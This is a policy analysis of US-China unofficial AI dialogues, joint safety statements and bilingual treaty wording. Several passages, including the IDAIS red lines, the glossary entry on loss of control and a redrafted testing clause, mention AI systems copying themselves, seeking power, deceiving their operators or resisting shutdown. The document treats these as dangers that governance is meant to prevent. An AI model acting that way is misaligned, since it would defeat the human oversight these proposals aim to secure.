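The strongest evidence that unofficial dialogues have added something concerns human control of nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima seven months later. At the webinar, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, presented their statement as an endorsement of what the experts had already worked out.

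The United States had made the commitment on its own in 2022, so the American experts weren't offering anything new. But Chinese experts accepted the principle in a private dialogue months before their government affirmed it. They may have persuaded officials in Beijing, or known what those officials already thought. In the second case, the dialogue didn't change Chinese policy, but it gave Americans early notice that a joint statement might be possible.

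A participant in the Thailand meeting made the broader claim to DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The participant's reasoning was that officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. That is plausible, but the participant had an obvious interest in crediting Track II. Both countries had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that month, so AI could have reached the summit in other ways.

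The Geneva talks count against the organizers. More than four years of expert discussion had supplied plenty of topics, but the two governments still hadn't agreed on an agenda before they met. The April 2024 article had suggested one that included unintended military escalation, attacks on critical infrastructure and the release of dangerous pathogens, but the delegations arrived with different expectations. Hass has since called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared."

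This kind of influence is hard to prove, partly because the meetings are private. Officials have little reason to say where they got an idea they adopted, and they leave no trace when they ignore one. But a Track II dialogue costs little compared with what it might prevent. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a grant of $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue, and a donor might reasonably pay that for a small chance of averting a military crisis.

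### Advice for organizers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published two papers of practical advice. The first, by Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, draws on the history of similar meetings, handbooks on Track II and the authors' own experience. It concentrates on dialogues about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and recommends that organizers:

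- choose participants who are well connected and trustworthy but willing to look beyond official positions;
- invite people with differing views of the other country, and take money only from non-partisan funders;
- keep secret who said what, and consider withholding some names;
- consider publishing a summary, so that people in each country know that experts in the other are worried too.

Inviting other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two rivals, but it is harder to get right. Of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, Guest and colleagues counted India as the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. Inviting the best-known foreign experts could therefore leave the Chinese participants outnumbered by those from American allies, which would be unlikely to ease a fear of containment.

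The paper also advises against dwelling on military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think about who is winning. But the Brookings–Tsinghua and Thailand groups focused on military uses, and the only official agreement plausibly traceable to Track II is about nuclear weapons. The advice may still suit meetings of AI researchers, who have technical problems to work on together. For former officials and generals, a military accident may be the most obvious shared danger.

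The second paper asks what participants can discuss without giving away secrets. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two kinds of leak. One helps a rival build more dangerous AI. The other reveals how capable a country's systems already are. They sort topics roughly as follows:

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety practices | General lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | How a developer tests a particular unreleased model |
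| Regulation | What each country has learned from its own rules | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Routes to catastrophe | Published research | Problems seen only inside a company |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | When researchers should withhold results | How a developer protects its model weights |

Even a remark that seems harmless can reveal what a model can do. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing whether its model can help make biological weapons, listeners may conclude that the model has become good at biology. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so explaining them to a rival would help it improve its models' usefulness as well as their safety.

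Guest and Williams had in mind the worries of policymakers, especially American ones, but the limits they propose would also address a Chinese worry that safety cooperation is a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. An agenda confined to published research and general lessons protects both countries. It also excludes some of the most useful evidence, because developers often see new dangers first in models they haven't released.

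### Who is in the room

Chinese participants tend to have closer ties to their government than American ones do, and Guest and colleagues expect this to limit what some of them can say. For example, Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that two leading figures in Chinese AI safety are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's State Council. An American can't easily tell whether such a person is exploring an idea or conveying an official message.

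Those ties also help an organizer who wants to reach Beijing. The anonymous American in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the US team, and didn't mind. The American told DefenseScoop that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. The American channel is less certain because it runs partly through former officials who debrief old colleagues "over a beer," and it weakens when those colleagues leave office. The team in Thailand had a more reliable arrangement, with one Pentagon meeting beforehand and another planned for afterwards. Those meetings are good evidence of access, but not of any change in policy.

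Dialogues can also gather people who already agree. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former US diplomat Kimmel, cites Concordia AI's count of twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. But a government may learn less from twelve meetings of like-minded people than from one meeting with a skeptic. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had experience of talks with China, and six people from Track II or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The Track II and AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

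Kimmel's sample of thirteen people, found through contacts and referrals, is weak evidence. The gap could arise because optimists are more likely to join dialogues, or because years of failed negotiations have made former officials too pessimistic. Organizers add to this selection bias when they pick participants for being constructive, as the handbooks recommend. Even so, participants are far from full agreement. At the Brookings webinar, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, doubted that current methods would lead to AI that matches the full range of human abilities, while Xiao said that Chinese experts were divided on the question. A proposal that assumes such AI is imminent would lose some Chinese readers from the start.

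### When suspicion came from the American side

In the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, began a technical exchange with their Chinese counterparts. The scientists worked on arms control and on protecting nuclear material from theft, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration of safeguards in Beijing. The next year, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange ended amid the controversy.

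The best-known allegation, about the W-88 warhead, concerned a theft that supposedly began before the exchange did. Los Alamos dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China, and he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling defense information. The exchange was not strictly Track II, because the laboratories belonged to the two governments, and it ended despite having official approval.

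Private meetings have had similar trouble. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms. Guest and colleagues recount that the conferences lost credibility in the United States partly because one of their main funders seemed too friendly to communism, and that the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack.

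American participants in AI dialogues could face the same accusation, and a careful choice of topics wouldn't fully protect them. Guest and Williams address only leaks that arise from the agenda, not the risk that attending a meeting makes someone easier to spy on. Briefing American officials before and after each session, as the Thailand team arranged to do, offers some protection. Those officials would find it harder to call a meeting disloyal if they had seen the agenda in advance and not objected.

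## Does it matter who writes the proposal?

People tend to rate an offer lower when they learn that an adversary made it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, and it suggests that an American name on a proposal could hurt it in Beijing whatever the proposal contains. Experiments with ordinary people support the effect fairly well, but there is much less evidence that adding Chinese authors would counter it. Chinese and Western experts have written several texts together, and governments have adopted almost nothing from them.

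### Reactive devaluation

In 1986 Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues at Stanford University asked passers-by in California about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. The researchers attributed the same plan to President Reagan, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or unnamed policy analysts, depending on whom they were asking. Among people who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent said that it favored the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 percent for the analysts' plan and 44 percent for Gorbachev's. People rated the analysts' plan almost as favorably as Reagan's, so most of the gap between Reagan's plan and Gorbachev's came from the adversary's name.

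The effect can occur even without a foreign enemy. The Stanford group also studied students who wanted their university to sell its shares in companies operating in South Africa. The students tended to think less of whichever compromise the university was supposedly about to adopt. An offer may lose some of its appeal just because the other side has made it, and a co-author can't do much about that.

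*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested the idea in a live conflict, using real peace plans. Israeli Jews liked an Israeli-written plan less when it was attributed to the Palestinians. In a separate study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Jewish hawks and Israeli Arabs, but not Jewish doves, thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries.

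The adversary's reaction can have a similar effect. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews viewed a concession by Israel more favorably when a news report said that the Palestinians had rejected it. By the same logic, an American official who publicly welcomes a Chinese-written clause may make it harder to defend in Beijing.

This distrust can be rational. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. Suppose American drafters could write 200 clauses, half of which would harm China, and they propose all of the harmful ones but only half of the harmless ones. Beijing would receive 150 clauses, two thirds of them harmful, and a Chinese official would be right to distrust a clause because Americans wrote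 it. Now suppose a Chinese co-author can strike clauses, and she removes 90% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. Of the 60 left, only one in six would be harmful. If she can only comment and the Americans ignore her, the share stays at two thirds.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a co-author's power over the text matters more than her nationality. She also has to be able to recognize a harmful clause, which is difficult in AI because the American companies at the frontier may know better than anyone else whom a given limit would slow down.

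The experiments tested ordinary respondents, not state negotiators. Officials have staff who can read a text closely, so they should rely less on the author's name as a shortcut. But they also deal with the rivalry every day, and a Chinese official who accepts an American text may have to defend it to suspicious colleagues. The hawks in the Israeli studies are therefore probably a better guide to how negotiators would react than the average respondent. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons fits the theory, but other things besides authorship had also changed since the American request.

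### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The boldest texts with Chinese co-authors come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the series in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signers of the first four statements. The signers in Beijing in March 2024 included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research.

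The Beijing signers proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

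To enforce these lines, they wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its regulations passed an international audit. If Washington had proposed shutting countries out of world markets for failing such an audit, many Chinese readers would have called it containment, with some reason.

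Chinese scientists and executives signed it anyway. Joint authorship may have made a hard demand tolerable, or these signers may never have shared the officials' suspicions. Showing the same text to similar Chinese readers under American names would settle the matter, but nobody did that. According to IDAIS, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines to them the next day. This is the organizers' account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

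Later statements suggest what Chinese participation may have changed. The first statement, quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for independent third-party audits of frontier developers. By the Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists wanted developers to prove the safety of their systems to "domestic authorities," according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, though they kept the link to market access. In Shanghai in July 2025, they proposed an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The newest statement, from London in April 2026, recommends that the leading AI countries each build their own capacity to evaluate frontier systems. Domestic evaluation suits a government that refuses foreign inspectors, so the Chinese scientists may have pushed for it. Many American officials would also prefer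 it.

*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, carries the London statement in both languages and says the participants drafted and signed it together. They warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They recommended capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release, backed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone." They thought such delays were particularly important for open-weight frontier models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. On this point the Chinese participants went well beyond Cai Cuihong, who warned against turning open-source models into a security matter.

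The institute labels the English version the original and the Chinese version the official translation. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake," while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The proposal doesn't depend on these figures, but a Chinese negotiator who had treated the Chinese text as equally binding would probably have caught the mismatch, which suggests that the real drafting took place in English.

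There is no sign that any government has adopted an IDAIS statement.

### Singapore and Tianjin

The Singapore Consensus is a milder document with a better-documented drafting process. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's account of the first edition in 2025, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries were involved. Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe the drafting of the second edition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The starting text drew on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and on other recent lists of research priorities. It then went to a steering committee and to everyone at a conference in Singapore in May, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments.

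Chinese institutions held five of the committee's 14 seats, and one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese participation was substantial, but the account of the process doesn't show who asked for which change. One priority is hardware that lets a company or government prove it is keeping a promise without exposing proprietary information, which would help with Cai's objection to intrusive audits. Western researchers also want this hardware, so its inclusion is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

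The document avoids most of what makes the IDAIS statements contentious. Policy research is outside its scope, and Casper and Mindermann call it "not a policy document." It doesn't require anyone to stop a training run or open a laboratory. A government could use it to decide which research to fund, but it contains no agreement for two governments to sign.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines began as a Chinese initiative. China had urged the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, to agree on a model code of conduct for biologists. Tianjin University then worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. In 2021 they produced ten principles that institutions can use to write their own codes. The subjects include training, responsible research and care in publishing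 findings.

Because the project grew out of a Chinese proposal, nobody had to persuade Beijing that it wasn't an American trap. China asked the treaty's members to endorse the guidelines at their 2022 review conference, but they did not. Starting with a Chinese idea can win over the Chinese government, but other governments still have to agree. The guidelines are also voluntary and require no one to give anything up, so they are a weak test of whether Chinese authorship could win support for a rule that does.

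### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Instead of co-writing a proposal, each side can write its own version. The two governments did something similar at the United Nations in 2024, when each led a resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's.

In May 2024, 16 companies made promises about severe risks in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the summit's organizers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, so a missing invitation doesn't explain their absence. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*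 (2024).

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | Companies set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Companies set "realistic" risk baselines |
| If safeguards can't keep risk below that level | The company won't develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Testing | Internal and outside experts look for severe and novel threats | Experts test models before release or update, with emphasis on fields such as healthcare and finance |
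| Disclosure | Each company publishes a safety framework before the next summit | Companies disclose their safety measures and each model's capabilities and limits |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. The comparison is fair for testing and transparency, but it omits the most important difference. In Seoul, the companies said they would not build a model at all in an extreme case, and the Chinese text has no equivalent. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese text has more on data security and infrastructure, and it at least mentions open-source releases.

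The companies rejected a foreign text and accepted a domestic one, but the two texts differed in content as well as author. The domestic text left out the promise to stop, which Chinese companies might have refused from a Chinese author too. The episode therefore can't isolate the effect of authorship as the Reagan–Gorbachev experiment did by keeping the plan the same.

Singer still gives good reasons to think domestic authorship matters. He argues that a governance idea needs visibly Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy in China. Beijing published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration. The industry alliance also works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and its pledges have become law before. New America's *Translation* (2019) covers an early example, a draft pledge on self-discipline in the AI industry. According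 to Singer, the alliance's work in this period formed the basis for later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, far more influence than any IDAIS statement has had.

In July 2025, CnAISDA, a Chinese network of AI safety bodies, revised the commitments and brought them closer to the foreign texts in some respects. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds promises to guard against misuse in high-risk settings and to share experience internationally. However, it drops an earlier reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and still contains no promise to stop. If each side writes its own text, each can leave out the part it likes least without the other being in a position to object.

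### Objections to relying on co-authors

Chinese co-authors don't speak for the Chinese government, and the contributors in Singapore took part in their individual capacities. But they aren't marginal figures. MIRI names Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and all three have signed IDAIS statements. Two officials of the state think tank that led the work on the Chinese commitments signed the Shanghai statement. Having such co-authors makes a proposal more credible because it is harder to dismiss catastrophic risk as a foreign invention. Their support is still poor evidence that the government would find the terms acceptable, as the Beijing statement's market-access clause shows.

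Chinese co-authors may also simply lend their names to a finished Western draft. Some have done more than that: Yao and Zhang helped found IDAIS, and a Chinese organization supplied a lead writer in Singapore. But the London statement seems to have begun in English, and the Singapore writers started from a report with a Canadian chair, so a skeptical Chinese reader can reasonably ask what the Chinese participants had the power to remove.

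The most serious worry for the Chinese co-authors is trouble at home. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA has to navigate "substantial domestic challenges" as well as geopolitical tensions. A scientist who signs a call for international audits makes it easy for domestic rivals to accuse him of helping foreigners restrain Chinese companies. Yao signed the first four IDAIS statements and took part in the London meeting, so someone of his standing can evidently bear that risk. A junior researcher may judge it differently, and the people who decided not to sign don't appear on any list. Parallel authorship is safer because Chinese scientists can bring an idea home and let a Chinese body publish it as its own.

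### What counts as real co-authorship

A Chinese co-author should help choose the subject before anyone writes a draft. In Tianjin, the Chinese side had chosen the subject years earlier. If American authors have already decided to propose a limit on training runs, for example, a Chinese partner can weaken the limit but can't change the subject to a danger that worries Chinese officials more.

Each side also needs a veto over every sentence, and readers need to know it had one. Otherwise they have no reason to think the Chinese authors removed anything harmful. The authors would have to agree on the Chinese and English versions together and give both equal standing. They would also need time to consult engineers and officials at home, which a weekend conference ending in a signing ceremony doesn't allow.

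The clause Chinese authors are most likely to veto is a promise to stop building a model whose risks nobody can control, since the Chinese industry commitments left it out twice. The American authors would then have to decide whether the rest is worth signing. A shared rule on testing probably is, if the text doesn't present testing as a substitute for stopping. If the Americans restore the promise after the Chinese authors have struck it, they lose the main benefit of having Chinese authors.

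## Which words could both governments sign?

Co-authors who agree on a rule still have to express it in two languages, and some obvious terms, such as "AI safety," mean different things in Beijing and Washington. Both governments are most likely to sign wording that describes what an AI system must not do, such as copying itself without permission. The wording can also borrow the Chinese official phrase that AI should remain "under human control," which is close to what American officials say. Most other Chinese stock phrases contain either no commitment or a criticism of American policy.

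### China's own wording varies

China has set out its position for foreign readers in three main texts. The first is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The second is the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out at a conference in Shanghai. The third is President Xi's speech at the same annual conference a year later, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

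| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Safety and controllability" | "Secure and controllable"; "always under human control" |
| Development and security | "Equal emphasis" on both | No set phrase | AI should gallop "with both speed and stability" |
| The United Nations | Talks "within the United Nations framework" | The "main channel" | An "important role" |
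| "Community with a shared future" | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Foreign restrictions | Opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |

Beijing left several of these phrases out of its own texts, so it evidently doesn't need every phrase every time. A drafter can often choose the mildest version and still quote a Chinese source.

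### What each phrase commits a signer to

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security." English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and misbehaving systems, and "security" for attackers or threats to the state. Translators have to choose between the two, and they don't always agree. In a passage of Xi's speech about how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, the official English version has "security," while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety." The title of a Chinese national standard contains *anquan* twice. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translates the first as "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety" in its English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*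 (2025).

If a treaty required "*anquan* testing" of AI models, a Chinese agency could comply by testing for politically forbidden content, and an American one by looking for Chinese back doors. The drafter has to name the danger because the word *anquan* doesn't specify one.

"Secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) has been an official Chinese phrase since at least 2019, when it appeared in the country's national AI governance principles. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. If American officials agreed to the phrase thinking it meant that people could shut an AI system off, they might later hear it used to defend a ban on American chips.

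Xi also used a narrower term in July, when he called for measures to prevent "loss of control" (*shikong*). Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. She doesn't take it as proof that China's leaders worry, as many Western researchers do, about systems with the wrong goals. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal dealt more broadly with preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

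"Always under human control" is the most useful of the phrases. It resembles the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, and Bessent has used similar words. By itself it requires nothing, but the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025, makes it more concrete. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the framework's principle that humans should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and its suggestion of "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

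The framework isn't binding. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version, from 2024, to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Chinese standards bodies had also drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. Beijing therefore has its own reason to want the phrase taken seriously, although its concern about control also covers chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects.

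Few governments would object to language about balancing development and security. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang called for this balance in July 2025, and the Trump administration already wants AI to develop quickly. But the language is easy to sign because it gives either government grounds to reject any limit that slows its companies down, which should worry a drafter. Only one of the Action Plan's 13 points is mainly about safety, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk. The language would do the least harm in a preamble, separate from the obligations.

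If Washington agreed to call the UN the "main channel," it might be told later that a bilateral rule had no standing until the UN took it up. The Action Plan uses the phrase in a passage about developing countries and a UN agreement on digital technology, but Chinese diplomats apply it to AI governance in general. Saying that the UN has an "important role," as Xi did, avoids this problem. He used those words at the conference where China launched its own AI organization, WAICO, so he may not have wanted to promise the UN too much either.

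The "community with a shared future for mankind" is one of Xi's best-known foreign policy slogans. China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* reports that when Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, a foreign ministry spokesperson tied it to that slogan and to three of his other programs, on development, security and civilization. Signing a text that contains the phrase therefore looks like endorsing all of them. The two later texts omit it, so the drafter can too.

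The objection to "overstretching the national security concept" is harder to avoid, because it comes directly after the sentence about human control in Xi's speech. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, treat it as a rebuke to the United States for restricting technology. No American administration that kept its export controls could sign it. In September Xiao quoted almost all of Xi's safety passage as a sign that the two countries were converging, but left this sentence out. Negotiators might be able to do the same, though cutting it from a communiqué would be harder than cutting it from an essay in English.

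A drafter can also answer part of the objection without repeating it. A clause could state that the agreement covers only the dangers it lists and gives no grounds for restricting anything else. This would address the worry that "security" expands to cover everything, and Washington could sign it because it doesn't mention chips.

### What 44 documents have in common

Chinese texts written for foreigners may not reflect how officials and companies write for each other. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes international declarations and compares 44 documents written mostly for domestic use, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The documents include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models.

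Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and tagged 430 passages by risk or governance method. Two authors then independently rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that the two sides mostly understood the subject differently. The researchers did not measure how often different readers tagged a passage the same way, so the ratings depend a good deal on judgment.

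Agreement was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and telling users too little, and on two measures, bringing companies and experts together and using AI to improve safety. It was weak on privacy, liability and disclosure. It was moderate on the subjects closest to catastrophic risk, including dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and red-teaming.

Both countries' documents call for testing before release, but they mean different tests, a difference that "moderate" can conceal. American documents call for testing whether a model's help makes it easier for someone to build a biological weapon than it would be without AI. A state-linked Chinese institute tested whether models gave forbidden answers about hazardous chemicals, which it put under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies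 itself or evades oversight, but far more discussion of it in American texts.

They also found that American documents treat outside evaluators as desirable, while Alibaba's white paper presents them as an option for companies that can't do the testing themselves.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the Chinese side has since moved closer to American concerns. Framework 2.0 includes a warning that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, as well as the measures against loss of control. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump has rescinded. Vice President Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." The study is therefore a better guide to Chinese vocabulary than to what this White House would sign.

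Trump has used a different word, issuing an order and a memorandum on AI *security* in June 2026, as Xiao notes. The ambiguity of *anquan* is useful here, because an English text can say "security" to please Washington while the Chinese text keeps *anquan*. But the US also justifies its export controls on grounds of "national security", so a Chinese reader who sees the English version may suspect that the new agreement is part of the same policy.

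### A glossary in two halves

In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the American and Chinese experts each wrote their own glossary so that readers could compare what the two teams meant by a term. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), first appeared in August 2024, and the team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

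Parallel definitions suit experts who can't commit their governments, because the experts don't have to agree on what a word means, but this postpones the disagreement. A negotiator who wants a common definition has to write one, and the American entries show how tricky that is.

The American team defines "AI controllability" as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" a system's decision-making and output. A filter that keeps a chatbot from mentioning a banned subject manages its output, so this definition would cover censorship. "Loss of control" is a better term for drafting. It means humans can't direct or oversee a system, for example because it deceives them, improves itself or copies itself, which are behaviors a tester can look for.

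Under the entry for "catastrophic risk," an event counts if it would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Twenty percent is about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 50 million Americans would not count unless it also met the second condition. The definition may work for discussing nuclear war, but copying it into an agreement on AI would exclude nearly every incident worth reporting.

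The two governments could also use terms that neither of them wrote. Xiao suggests organizing the official talks around the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. Neither side would be adopting the other's language. The categories are broad enough to set an agenda, but much too broad for a rule.

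### Two resolutions and a slogan

In 2024 the United States and China each supported a UN General Assembly resolution on AI written in the other's terms. The American resolution, 78/265, is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The Chinese one, 78/311, is about "capacity-building," which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and both leave out military AI.

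The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" was especially acceptable to both governments. It came from the title of Biden's AI order, and China accepted it in the American resolution and reused it in its own. It helped that Beijing already used the word "trustworthy," which appears in the 2023 Initiative and in an appendix to Framework 2.0. An expert quoted by China Daily described that framework as a response to international concepts such as "trustworthy AI." China also endorsed the American text's language on human rights. The United States backed a Chinese text that called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can read as a complaint about export controls and Washington as a general wish.

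"Controllable" and "community with a shared future" appear in neither resolution's title. Their absence is weaker evidence than the presence of the phrases that survived, because negotiators may have struck them out or China may never have asked for them. Both resolutions are also non-binding, so governments had little reason to fight over each word. They would probably fight harder over a requirement to test models.

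Western governments have objected before to wording that merely resembled a Chinese slogan. In 2020 Britain, acting for several countries including the United States and India, objected to the words "common future" in a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because they sounded too much like Xi's phrase. The final version used different wording. A drafter who includes a slogan as a courtesy to Beijing could lose the support of Western governments that have no objection to the rest of the text.

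Slogans also get into UN documents when a country has its own text circulated. China's ambassador used a covering letter to have the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Zhang, 2023) circulated to the General Assembly under five agenda items. Circulation needs no one's agreement, so a document number doesn't show that other countries approved the contents. Foreigners who aren't signing for a government may be more willing to accept such wording. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of two leaders of the project in which Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrote a report for the World Internet Conference, a China-based forum. The report includes both a "United Nations-centered" framework and the "shared future" slogan.

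### Redrafting one sentence

Suppose a Western policy institute proposes this rule:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must have independent evaluators test it for loss-of-control risks, and must not release it if those risks are unacceptable.

A version in shared terms might read:

> So that AI always remains under human control, each government will require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems to test, before release, whether a system tries to copy itself without permission, deceive its operators or resist being shut down. Developers will not release a system that does any of these things until they have corrected the fault.

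| Change | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "always remains under human control" | Beijing sees its own phrase, and Washington can live with it | Nothing, provided the phrase doesn't replace the test |
| "A developer must" becomes "each government will require" | Each country enforces the rule on its own companies | Neither can see directly whether the other does |
| "Independent evaluators" disappears | Nobody has to admit foreign inspectors | A company can mark its own work |
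| "Loss-of-control risks" becomes three kinds of behavior | Both languages describe the same test, and a censorship check doesn't count | Misbehavior that nobody foresaw falls outside the list |
| "Frontier model" becomes "most capable general-purpose AI systems" | Avoids a term that Dong associates with industrial policy | Still no threshold, so a government could exempt a favored company |
| "Unacceptable" becomes "until it has corrected the fault" | A failed test has a definite consequence | Doesn't limit training, or use inside the company |

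The worst loss is independence, but the sentence could restore some of it by requiring an evaluator from the developer's own country that had no part in building the system. Beijing could accept that without giving foreigners access to the model. It would still be a real concession, because Chinese documents treat outside testing as optional.

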